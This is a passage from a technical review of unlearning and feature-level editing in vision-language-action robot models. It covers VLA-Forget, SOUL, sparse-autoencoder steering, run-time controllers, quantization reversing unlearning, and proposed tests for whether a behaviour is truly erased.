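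Accuracy on retained behaviour also drops a lot. If the original model predicted 95% of the retained tokens correctly, a drop of 0.21 would leave 74%. Ranjan and Polyzou also allow a stricter measure, which counts a prediction as correct only if the whole sequence of tokens is right. Under that measure, the same drop would require single-token accuracy to fall only from 99.3% to 95.8%, assuming seven tokens and independent errors. Some of the loss may also come from overlap between wanted and unwanted behaviours in OpenVLA itself, the effect studied in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*.

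No setting avoided this loss. At the lowest learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, retained accuracy still fell by 0.18, while accuracy on the forget set fell by 0.79. Both drops are surprisingly large. Adam, the training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no adapter weight should have moved by more than about 0.001 under any of the listed schedules.

The success rates are the hardest to interpret. Open X-Embodiment consists of recordings, but measuring closed-loop success requires a robot or a simulator. Ranjan and Polyzou define success over attempts on LIBERO, "Open X-Embodiment evaluation slices" or tests with contradictory instructions, but their tables attribute the success rates to Open X-Embodiment. Their hardware list includes one graphics processor and no robot. If they counted movements that matched the recordings, the 78% is not a closed-loop success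 rate. The same doubt applies to the safety violations. The paper's pictures of a robot that stops reaching towards a person's hand are captioned as illustrations.

The settings are also inconsistent. The hyperparameter list gives an unlearning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the main results correspond to 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the sensitivity test, the success rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ is 71%. The results table refers to five random seeds, but the list gives only seed 42 and includes a note that the final paper should report three.

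Ranjan and Polyzou say that VLA-Forget gives no formal guarantee of erasure and that it depends on how well the three sets represent the behaviour and its near neighbours. The layer scores may work less well on other models or mixtures of tasks, and stronger forgetting can require editing more layers, which puts retained skills at greater risk. They did not test repeated removal requests. Each later removal would edit a model that has already lost some accuracy, so the damage could accumulate.

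## Suppressing the internal features that accompany a behaviour

SOUL (sparse feature policy unlearning) targets a model's activations, whereas VLA-Forget makes the recorded movements of an unwanted behaviour less likely. Lee and colleagues looked for features in the backbone that are unusually active when a robot fails in a particular way, then trained the model to activate them less.

The failure they chose is state hallucination, in which the robot carries on as if it had reached a state that it has not reached. It takes three forms:

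- In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in empty air without touching the object.
- In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper travels to the destination although the object is still where it was.
- In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing in it.

If the object slips out of the gripper, the failed grasp doesn't count as a hallucination, but carrying on to the destination without the object does.

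SOUL is closer to repairing a fault than to deleting data on request, because the examples to forget are the model's own failed attempts. Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the unwanted data, but here there is no set of training data to remove, so that comparison isn't possible.

### Scoring the features

In successful attempts, the model's attention was concentrated on the gripper and the target object. In hallucinated ones, more of it went to the background. Lee and colleagues therefore measured features separately for each region of the image:

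1. They record the backbone's activations at the image positions and train SAEs on them, with 4,096 features of which 100 can be active at once. They do this at five layers of OpenVLA and four layers of π0.5's backbone.
2. For each frame, they average a feature's activation over the patches that show one region, such as the gripper. The simulator supplies the outlines of the regions, and for real images the researchers marked them by hand.
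3. They take the highest value in each attempt, because a grasp occupies only a small part of it.
4. They average these peaks over three groups of attempts: failures with hallucination (H), failures without it (N), and successes without it (S). Attempts in which the robot hallucinated but still succeeded belong to none of the groups.

Three scores compare the averages:

hallucination = H − (S + N)/2

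separation = H − N

success = S − (H + N)/2

The forget score is hallucination + separation − success. Suppose the gripper covers four patches, and in one frame a feature's activations there are 0, 1, 4 and 3. The average is 2. Suppose also that this is the highest value in that attempt, and that the group averages are H = 2.0, N = 0.6 and S = 0.4. The hallucination score is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, the separation is 1.4, and the success score is 0.4 − 1.3 = −0.9. The forget score is therefore 1.5 + 1.4 + 0.9 = 3.8.

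The three parts add up to 2.5H − 1.5S − N, which makes it easy to compare other invented features:

| Invented feature | H | N | S | Forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active mainly during hallucinations | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Active in every kind of failure | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Active whenever the arm carries something, or acts as if it does | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Strongly active all the time | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

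The score works as intended on the first three rows. It ranks the carrying feature low, which protects it, and the robot needs that feature when it really is holding something. The last row shows a weakness in the score. Because the formula does not divide by a feature's usual activation, a feature that is strong in every attempt can outrank one that is specific to hallucinations.

### Training against ten features

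Lee and colleagues select the five combinations of region and feature with the highest forget scores, and the five with the highest success scores to retain. They freeze the SAE and train LoRA adapters in the robot model on two terms, where z is a selected feature's activation:

L(forget) = average of z² over the forget features, on hallucinated failures

L(retain) = −(average of z over the retain features), on clean successes

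loss = L(forget) + λ × L(retain)

The first term's pressure on an activation z weakens as z approaches zero, and stops there. Its slope is 2z, so when an activation falls from 2 to 0.2, the pressure falls from 4 to 0.4. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, and neither does the retain term, which rewards ever higher activations. Unlike VLA-Forget's anchor, the retain term also doesn't hold the model to its original outputs.

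Neither term in the loss measures the robot's movements. Training lowers some activations and raises others, and whether the robot grasps better depends on how the rest of the model uses them. In π0.5, all the selected features are in the backbone, and information flows from the backbone to the action expert but not back, so this loss cannot change the expert's weights.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

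Lee and colleagues tested OpenVLA on three LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5 on six tasks from RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens. Clean success means the robot completed the task without hallucinating.

| Model | Policy | Attempts with hallucination | Overall success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA | Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
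| OpenVLA | SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| π0.5 | Original | 40.0% | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| π0.5 | Gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| π0.5 | SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

These percentages give whole numbers of attempts if OpenVLA made 50 and π0.5 made 105. If those were the totals, SOUL added 16 successes in OpenVLA, which is more than three standard errors, and 13 in π0.5, which is a little under two. Hallucinations fell by between two and three standard errors in both models.

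Gradient ascent is a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues used it to raise the error on the failed attempts, which also contain many useful movements, and included no examples of behaviour to keep. VLA-Forget had already been compared with NPO and SalUn, which did much better than gradient ascent, but Lee and colleagues knew of no earlier unlearning baseline for robot policies.

On a Franka Research 3 arm, the researchers fine-tuned both models on the target tasks and then applied SOUL. Over 50 attempts, clean success rose by an average of 20 percentage points and failures with hallucination fell by 22 points, each a difference of about ten attempts at most.

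On average, 89% of the successful attempts and hallucination-free stages remained so after the edit. Of the attempts that had failed, 40% now succeeded. Some of these changes might have happened without the edit, because π0.5 starts each movement from random noise and can succeed on a second try. Running the original policy twice would show how often outcomes change without the edit.

The paper also reports that SOUL corrected 78% of hallucinated events. This figure is probably an average that gives each stage equal weight, because grasp hallucinations, the most common kind, fell only from 70.0% to 44.0% in OpenVLA. The rare kinds would then raise the average. For example, place hallucinations in π0.5 fell from 1.9%, or about two attempts, to zero.

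The next table gives averages over the two models for different versions of the method.

| Version | Attempts with hallucination | Overall success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 55.0% | 34.0% | 27.5% |
| Full SOUL | 33.5% | 56.2% | 52.2% |
| No retain term | 36.8% | 55.2% | 48.3% |
| Forget features chosen by hallucination score alone | 39.9% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Features chosen at single image positions | 41.5% | 47.3% | 41.3% |
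| Features averaged over the whole image | 45.8% | 42.7% | 38.3% |

Most of the gain in overall success comes from training against the forget features. Removing the retain term, which trains the model on its own successes, lowered overall success by only one point. The choice of features also matters, since averaging over the whole image instead of by region cut the gain by more than half.

### Whether the features cause the failure

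A feature can accompany a hallucination without causing it. When the gripper closes on air, the camera shows a closed, empty gripper, and a feature that detects this will be active in exactly the attempts that Lee and colleagues want to prevent. It would get a high forget score although it is a consequence of the mistake. Suppressing it could remove a cue that the robot needs to notice the mistake and try again.

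The improvement in success suggests that SOUL did not simply do this. But training on ten features changes weights that affect many other features, and the improvement may come from those side effects. Lee and colleagues do not report a run with randomly chosen features or ordinary fine-tuning on the successful attempts, either of which would help separate the effect of these ten features from the effect of further training.

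Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, provide some of the missing causal evidence. They add a feature's direction v to the activation at every position, with strength α:

h ← h + αv

One feature in layer 5 of π0.5's backbone is normally active while the arm carries an object, and becomes stronger near the destination. When the researchers added it from the tenth time step onwards, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination in all three tasks they tried. In one task, it pushed the basket out of the way. The induced behaviour looks much like a transport hallucination. Another feature, normally active when the gripper is above an object, made the arm hover there without picking the object up.

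So a single feature can make the robot act as if it had already grasped something. However, the transport feature was active in over 99% of demonstration episodes, so it is also part of normal carrying. SOUL's score would therefore tend not to select it. The fault may lie in whatever activates the feature too early rather than in the feature itself. The evidence also covers only a few tasks, and Swann and colleagues describe the results without giving success rates.

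They also found that most features respond mostly to one scene or episode. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled examples labelled 98.4% of the features in that layer as "memorised" in this sense, compared with 94.9% in the same layer of a π0.5 trained on the more varied DROID data. Five forget features could therefore cover only a few scenes. Lee and colleagues report that their hallucination features recur across tasks and visual conditions, but a test on kitchens or objects not used to choose the features would be more convincing.

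### Switching features off during an attempt

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, choose features differently, starting from the gripper's path, and then test each feature by switching it off. A program finds the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce the path within a set error. These points usually mark moments such as a grasp or a release. The program then groups similar moments by image, robot state and timing, and keeps the groups that occur in at least half of a task's attempts.

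A feature scores highly if its activation changes at these moments, either peaking briefly or stepping up or down. A constant activation scores zero, however strong. This would filter out the feature in the earlier table that was strongly active all the time.

To switch a feature off without disturbing the rest of the activation, Jin and colleagues use

h′ = h + decode(z′) − decode(z)

where z holds the SAE's original feature activations and z′ the edited ones. The part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. This matters in OpenVLA, which almost always fails when a reconstruction replaces the activation before the last layer, as Grant and colleagues also found. SOUL avoids the problem because it uses the SAE only to measure features during training.

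The table shows closed-loop success on LIBERO after switching off one feature at a time. Ranges cover four layers.

| Location | No edit | Features that change at key moments | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, the chosen features clearly matter more than random ones. In π0.5's backbone, removing any one of them does almost nothing, which fits the redundancy that Grant and colleagues found. Swann and colleagues still changed the robot's behaviour by adding a feature in the same backbone. The two results are compatible because adding one feature strongly can redirect the robot even if several others can replace that feature when it is removed.

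SOUL's π0.5 features are in that same backbone, where removing one feature has little effect, so the benefit of training against five probably depends on wider changes in the weights. Switching off 16 random features at once in the first backbone layer cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%, but doing so in the second-to-last layer had hardly any effect. Jin and colleagues left out the last backbone layer because π0.5 discards its output before the expert runs, but Lee and colleagues searched that layer too. A feature read from its output could not cause a movement, although training against it would still change the layers before it.

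The chosen features affect more than one task. When Jin and colleagues suppressed features chosen from one task while OpenVLA performed another, success fell by 17.3 points, compared with 17.8 on the original task. In the action expert, where they reduced the features by 30% instead of removing them, success fell by 24.0 points on the original task and 26.9 on the other. These features probably contribute to reaching, grasping or releasing in general. SOUL's tests cover only pick-and-place tasks, so they don't measure whether the edit harmed skills such as opening a drawer or wiping a table.

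Adjusting a feature's strength can be more useful than removing the feature. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature in the action expert by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and still completed all 30 attempts. With another feature and task, it lifted the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher and completed all 20 attempts. The first feature came from a random sample, so finding it did not require their ranking. The safe range can be narrow, though. In the action expert, success went from near zero to normal over a small range of strengths, and slightly too much suppression made the arm unstable. On a real arm, the researchers limited the strengths in advance to protect the robot and people nearby.

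### Correcting only as much as necessary

A fixed change is too strong in some situations and too weak in others. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calculate a new one each time the model runs. They first train a linear probe to predict something about the robot's behaviour, such as how high it will lift an object, from the average activation of a backbone layer. If the prediction is already within the permitted range, the controller does nothing. If it is too low, the controller adds the smallest vector that raises it to the minimum:

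u = (minimum − prediction) × w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the probe's weight vector. Suppose w is (3, 4), the prediction is 0.08 metres and the minimum is 0.20 metres. The prediction is 0.12 metres too low, so u = 0.12 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.0144, 0.0192). This raises the prediction by 3 × 0.0144 + 4 × 0.0192 = 0.12 metres. The calculation adds about 1% to the running time.

Buurmeijer and colleagues applied the controller to π0.5 in three simulated experiments and three on a real arm. Two of the simulated experiments required the robot to lift an object at most 10 centimetres or at least 20. The controller made the robot meet these requirements much more often, and task success stayed high. Clipping the commanded movements directly also worked well in these two experiments.

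That simpler method cannot be used for choices such as where to grip an object. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted in the other four experiments, over 100 attempts in the simulation and 50 in each real task.

| Preferred behaviour | No intervention | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
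| Grasp full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose banana, not metal fork, for blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose glass bowl, not plastic, for oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller was the most effective method in all four. The value-vector results come from Häon and colleagues' method, which Jin and colleagues also tried on a real robot arm. It did not reliably steer the arm towards red or yellow chips, and its results overlapped with those of random vectors.

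The last two tasks are closest to removing an unsafe behaviour, and 50 correct choices out of 50 is a strong result. But the robot only had to pick up the right object, not finish loading the blender or the oven. With the mug, it still put a finger in the coffee in about a quarter of attempts. The controller guarantees only that the probe's prediction will be in range, and the arm may not do what the probe predicts. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety. The method also needs labelled examples of the behaviour, which they took from 50 attempts by the unmodified policy.

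A direction that predicts a behaviour may not also control it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when directions for reading and for steering exist, with some support from experiments on OpenVLA-OFT. It presents these experiments mainly as a proof of concept, and treats finding a representation that suits both purposes as an open problem.

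### An earlier version for image-text models

*SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used SAE features to suppress concepts in image-text models before anyone applied the idea to robots. It trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of the vision encoder. A feature scores highly if it makes up a larger share of the total activation on pictures that contain the concept than on pictures that don't. While the model runs, the method multiplies the selected features by −0.5, so an activation of 2 becomes −1, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

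The tests of SAUCE covered 60 concepts, including objects, sports, colours and emotions. When SAUCE was used to remove objects and sports from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model left the concept out of its description in 86.3% of cases and, in yes-or-no questions, denied that it was present in 91.5%. The best of four methods that change the weights reached 74.6% and 79.7%. With SAUCE, the model still recognised 90.6% of the other concepts of the same kind. When the questions were in Chinese or the model was stored at 4-bit precision, forgetting on the yes-or-no questions fell by about 5 points with SAUCE and by more than 10 with the two strongest other methods.

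The model often substituted a different concept for the suppressed one. With "bird" suppressed, it described a bird on a branch as a red and black cat. A wrong caption may be acceptable if the aim is to hide a concept, but a robot that mistakes a knife for a spoon is more dangerous than one that recognises the knife.

### Changing the weights or intervening at run time

The main advantage of changing the weights is that every copy of the edited model includes the correction. SOUL needs no SAE or image regions after training. A run-time controller works only while the program that applies it is running. Anyone who loads the original weights without it, whether on purpose or because a software update left it out, gets the original behaviour. Run-time methods are therefore a poor choice when a family wants its data removed, because whatever the model learned from their home is still in the weights.

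Being able to switch a correction off can be useful when the behaviour is an unsafe motion. An operator could run the controller only when the robot is near a knife, change its strength between attempts, or disable it if the arm starts to shake. An edit to the weights affects every task, including untested ones, and Jin and colleagues found overlap between tasks that makes some unintended damage likely. Several corrections are also easier to combine at run time. Li and colleagues suppressed multiple concepts together without further training and with little loss in the model's other abilities. With SOUL, a new request would require another round of training on a model that has already changed.

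An operator can remove the LoRA adapters that SOUL and VLA-Forget use and get the old policy back, so the difference is smaller than it appears. The edit becomes permanent only when the operator merges the adapters into the weights and deletes the original weights.

An engineer could also use a reversible intervention to decide whether to make a permanent edit. Before training against five features, they could switch the same five off in the unedited model and count the hallucinations. If the count fell and the robot still completed its other tasks, that would be good evidence that the features contribute to the failure. If nothing changed, the features might accompany the failure without causing it, or other features might be compensating for them.

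## Whether the behaviour is erased or can return

An edited model can pass ordinary tests and still contain most of what is needed to produce the old behaviour. An edit suppresses a behaviour if the robot no longer shows it, but erases it only if the behaviour can't easily be restored from what remains in the model. Researchers have to test for this by trying to bring the behaviour back, for example by briefly retraining the model or storing its weights at lower precision.

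### Skills that return after brief retraining

The best evidence from robot models is about unintended forgetting. For *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, KAIST and Microsoft trained π0 and GR00T N1.5 on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite, one after another. They measured forgetting by negative backward transfer (NBT), the average fall in a task's success rate as the model learns later tasks. For example, if a model succeeds in 90% of attempts just after learning a task, 30% after learning the next task and 10% after the one after that, the falls are 60 and 80 points, so the NBT for that task is 0.70.

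| What the model trains on at each stage | π0, LIBERO-Object | GR00T, LIBERO-Object | π0, LIBERO-Long | GR00T, LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task only | 0.696 | 0.752 | 0.562 | 0.758 |
| New task, with a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks need | 0.608 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.728 |
| New task and stored examples of earlier tasks | −0.007 | 0.004 | −0.070 | 0.082 |

Just after learning each LIBERO-Object task, π0 succeeded in 91.0% of attempts and GR00T in 96.4%. Without stored examples, both later lost about three quarters of that success. With 1,000 stored time steps per task, about a fifth of the data, they lost almost nothing. Even 100 time steps, about 2%, kept π0's NBT on LIBERO-Object down to 0.043. A few overlooked examples could therefore matter in unlearning. If an engineer mistakenly leaves 2% of the knife recordings in the retain set, training on that set might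 help preserve the unwanted handover.

The researchers then tested whether π0 had really lost the earlier tasks. They took its vision and language components after it had learned the next task, retrained the model on all the demonstrations of the earlier task, and counted the steps it needed to regain its best success rate. The table gives these steps as a fraction of the original training. BC-Transformer is a policy with about 15 million weights and much less pretraining than π0.

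| Suite | π0 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.066 | 1.36 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.067 | 1.80 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.062 | 0.33 |
| LIBERO-Long | 0.105 | 1.87 |

π0 originally trained for 10,000 steps per task, so recovery took at most about 1,050 steps. With eight examples per step, that is less than two passes through a task's demonstrations. The researchers conclude that π0 had kept much of the knowledge, while the small policy mostly had to learn the tasks again.

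The comparison probably overstates how much π0 kept. The original training started from a model that had not yet been trained on the following task, and the LIBERO-Object tasks all involve putting an item in a basket. A model that has just been trained on ketchup may learn the milk task more quickly, even without earlier training on milk. Testing this would require training a model on the same sequence without the milk task. π0 also differs from BC-Transformer in size and pretraining, so the results don't show which of the two helped it recover. The researchers did not run the recovery test on GR00T.

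They also tested which component was responsible for the forgetting, using π0 models trained with only ten stored time steps per task. They combined the vision and language components from before the next task with the action expert from after it, and vice versa. Both hybrids did worse on the earlier task than the original model but better than the fully updated one. In all four suites, updating the vision and language components caused more forgetting than updating the action expert.

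The researchers therefore call the vision-language part the dominant source of forgetting, but their training set-up may have contributed to this. In π0, they trained every weight in the vision encoder but only adapters in the language model and action expert. Huang and colleagues suspected that the same set-up caused lock-in. A hybrid model can also fail because its parts no longer match, even if each part still holds the information it needs.

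Whether a behaviour is erased or can return depends heavily on which parts of the model training can change. GR00T failed most of its earlier tasks after further training, even though its vision and language components were frozen. All of its forgetting therefore came from changes to the action component.

### Accidental forgetting and deliberate unlearning

When a model learns a new task, its loss has no term for the old one. Training therefore changes the weights only as the new task requires, and any part of the old behaviour that these changes don't disturb can survive. Unlearning directly targets the unwanted movements or the features that accompany them, so it might remove more of the behaviour.

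Unlearning methods are designed to do as little damage as possible. VLA-Forget edits a few layers and stops early, and SOUL trains adapters against a handful of features. A change just large enough to stop a behaviour may also be easy to reverse. π0's recovery shows that a large fall in success is weak evidence of erasure, though it doesn't prove that a deliberately removed behaviour would return as quickly.

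### How rounding can undo an edit

Engineers often store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, and OpenVLA worked about as well on a real robot with 4-bit weights as at full precision. But rounding the weights can remove a small edit. A common method divides the range of a block of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight to the nearest one, where N is the number of bits:

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

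rounded weight = step × round(weight / step)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. The step is 0.00625 with 8 bits and 0.1 with 4 bits. If unlearning changes another weight in the block from 0.230 to 0.238, rounding has the following effect:

| Precision | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.230 | 0.238 |
| 8-bit | 0.23125 | 0.2375 |
| 4-bit | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The edit survives with 8 bits, but with 4 bits it survives only in weights that cross a rounding boundary. For example, the same change would move a weight of 0.245 past the boundary at 0.25, so it would round to 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the weights are evenly spread between boundaries, about 8% of them cross one, and the other 92% round to the same values as they would have without the edit.

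Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first reported this effect in language models, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. After unlearning with methods that also protect the knowledge meant to be kept, the models still had an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit rounding. The next table shows one case, in which the researchers removed the Harry Potter novels using gradient ascent and a KL term on the retain set. The scores measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

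| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not listed | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model seems to have forgotten as much as the retrained one. When the weights were rounded to 4 bits, most of the text came back in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, which had never learned it. Rounding also raised the unlearned model's score on retained knowledge from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 4-bit score of 50.5. Rounding therefore seems to have reversed both the forgetting and the damage to retained knowledge, as one would expect if most weights rounded to the same values as before unlearning. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more sophisticated rounding methods, gave similar results on a set of news articles.

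Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by making larger changes to fewer parts of the model. The method worked for the novels, but in one case the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

The problem has not gone away. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report that the average share of knowledge kept about the news articles rises from about 13% to 54% with 4 bits. They attribute this to the shape of the forget loss around the edited weights. For a single weight, a rounding error ε changes the loss by approximately

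gε + ½Hε²

where g is the slope and H the curvature. If the slope is zero and the error is 0.05, a curvature of 4 changes the loss by 0.005, while a curvature of 400 changes it by 0.5. Wang and colleagues found that the forget loss curves much more sharply than the retain loss, so rounding can undo the forgetting while leaving other abilities mostly intact.

Their solution simulates rounding during training in the rows of weights where the forget loss is most sensitive compared with the retain loss, and trains only layers that matter more for forgetting than for retaining. Adding this to gradient ascent with a KL term reduced the 4-bit score on questions about the forgotten articles from 50.9 to 33.0. The retrained model in Zhang and colleagues' tests scored 36.0 with 4 bits, so by this measure the method removed at least as much as retraining did. But its score on retained articles was 38.9,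 compared with 46.5 for the retrained model.

LoRA adapters may also help unlearning survive rounding, which is relevant to both VLA-Forget and SOUL. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) trained adapters at higher learning rates than usual for unlearning, so that the changes would be large enough to cross rounding boundaries. They merged the adapters into the weights before rounding. In one experiment on the novels, the models' memory of the text stayed near zero after rounding to 4 bits. In another, the score on retained knowledge was 58.1, compared with 50.2 for ordinary training of all the weights.

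The result can differ if the adapters stay separate. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter weights and found that forgotten content came back, while accuracy on retained content hardly changed. Rounding to 8 bits was too fine to have this effect, and merged models behaved differently. Engineers therefore have to test the model in the exact form the robot will run.

### VLA-Forget at lower precision

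Ranjan and Polyzou are among the few who have tested unlearning in a robot model after rounding. The forget score in the next table is their rescaled error on the forget set, so higher is better. The last column compares how many points each method lost with the five that VLA-Forget lost.

| Method | Forget score: full / 8-bit / 4-bit | Safety violations: full / 8-bit / 4-bit | Forget score lost with 4 bits | How much smaller VLA-Forget's loss is |
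|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78 / 76 / 72 | 17% / 19% / 23% | 6 | 17% |
| SalUn | 89 / 87 / 78 | 12% / 8% / 10% | 11 | 55% |
| Gradient ascent | 93 / 82 / 80 | 5% / 12% / 16% | 13 | 62% |
| NPO | 90 / 85 / 82 | 8% / 10% / 13% | 8 | 38% |
| VLA-Forget | 93 / 91 / 88 | 5% / 6% / 8% | 5 | – |

VLA-Forget has the best forget score and the fewest violations at both lower precisions. Ranjan and Polyzou claim in their abstract that it reduces recovery after rounding by 55% compared with strong baselines, but the table supports that figure only for SalUn. The reduction is 38% compared with NPO, the strongest baseline overall, and 47% compared with the average loss of all four baselines. The difference between VLA-Forget and NPO is only three points, about as much as the main results can vary between random seeds.

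SalUn's results are also odd, because its violation rate fell from 12% to 8% after rounding to 8 bits, while its forget score got slightly worse. The violation rate may be noisy, or rounding may have made the robot worse at all actions, including the forbidden one. Success rates for the rounded models would help distinguish these explanations, but the table doesn't include them.

VLA-Forget's table also has no row for the original model. Rounding can damage a model's predictions in general, which would raise its error on the forget set and hide some of the recovery. In the Harry Potter experiment, the original model's score fell by more than 14 points when it was rounded to 4 bits. A five-point drop in VLA-Forget's forget score could therefore understate how much of the behaviour returned.

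In the published procedure, the precision tests come before an optional step that merges the adapters into the weights. If only the original weights were rounded and the adapters stayed at higher precision, the tests did not round VLA-Forget's edit. Merging the adapters before rounding might give a different result.

### What a claim of erasure should have to survive

Several tests could distinguish erasure from suppression. The table shows how the two published methods for unlearning in VLAs have done on these tests so far. It leaves out methods that intervene only while the robot is running, because they don't change the weights.

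| Test | VLA-Forget | SOUL |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed, compared with a model that never saw the data | Not reported | Not reported |
| Probes for the removed information | Not reported | Not reported |
| New wordings | Partly tested: violations in 5% of attempts, including some with contradictory instructions | Not reported |
| New scenes | Held-out examples only | Failed as erasure: with changed lighting and backgrounds, OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44% of attempts |
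| Lower precision | Some recovery: violations rose from 5% to 8% with 4 bits | Not reported |
| Repeated removal requests | Not reported | Not reported |

SSD, SalUn, gradient ascent and NPO have the same gaps as VLA-Forget when applied to OpenVLA. All four except SalUn had more violations after rounding.

One way to test whether an edit erased a behaviour is to measure how quickly the model relearns it. An engineer could retrain the edited model and a reference model, trained the same way but without the forget set, on the same few demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. If the reference model needs 1,000 steps to learn the behaviour and the edited model needs only 100, the edit probably left much of it in place. If both need about 1,000, that is good evidence that the edit erased the behaviour. The engineer should also teach both models a harmless new task, because a badly damaged model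 may learn everything slowly, including the unwanted behaviour.

SOUL has no such reference model, so the engineer could instead continue training the edited policy on ordinary successful demonstrations and see whether the hallucinations come back.

A probe's accuracy on the edited model should be compared with its accuracy on the reference model, which may be well above chance. A vision encoder can distinguish a particular family's medicine cabinet from other cabinets even if it has never seen that cabinet before. If a probe identifies the cabinet 90% of the time in the edited model and 70% in the reference model, this suggests that the edited model still has information from the family's recordings. Ranjan and Polyzou leave this kind of analysis to future work, but acknowledge that it would help show whether VLA-Forget removes knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

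Lee and colleagues show examples in which the features linked to hallucination became less active in the edited models. But SOUL trains the model to reduce those features, so this only confirms that the training worked as intended. The model could still represent the same information in other features. A more independent test would be to train a new probe on the edited model's activations to predict an imminent hallucination.

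**New wordings and scenes.** A robot that refuses "hand over the knife" should also be tested with "pass me the blade", with the same request in another language and with no instruction. An image can bring back unlearned content, so the tests should include unfamiliar knives, kitchens and camera positions. Some tests should start with the arm already holding the knife, in case the edit only stopped the arm from reaching for it. VLA-Forget's PushT experiment cannot test new wordings, because every example has the same added instruction.

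These tests need many attempts. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 6%, the chance of seeing none in 50 attempts is 4.5%, so 50 attempts without a violation rule out only rates above about 6%, with roughly 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 attempts without a violation.

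To test whether lower numerical precision brings the behaviour back, the engineer should round the original, edited and reference models in the same way, then measure both the unwanted behaviour and the robot's success at other tasks. The edited model passes if rounding brings it no closer to the original model than it brings the reference model.

When an engineer removes several behaviours in turn, they should, after each removal, retest all the earlier ones and the retained skills. If the first removal lowered accuracy on retained behaviour from 95% to 74%, as VLA-Forget may have done, and each later removal reduced it by the same proportion, accuracy would be about 45% after three removals.

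Later training, whether another removal or an ordinary update, could also undo an earlier removal. π0 lost much of its ability to do earlier tasks when it trained on new ones, and a robot might lose a learned suppression in the same way. Stored examples prevented most of the forgetting in π0, but using them to preserve removals would mean keeping every forget set, which an operator can't do if a family has asked for the deletion of its recordings.
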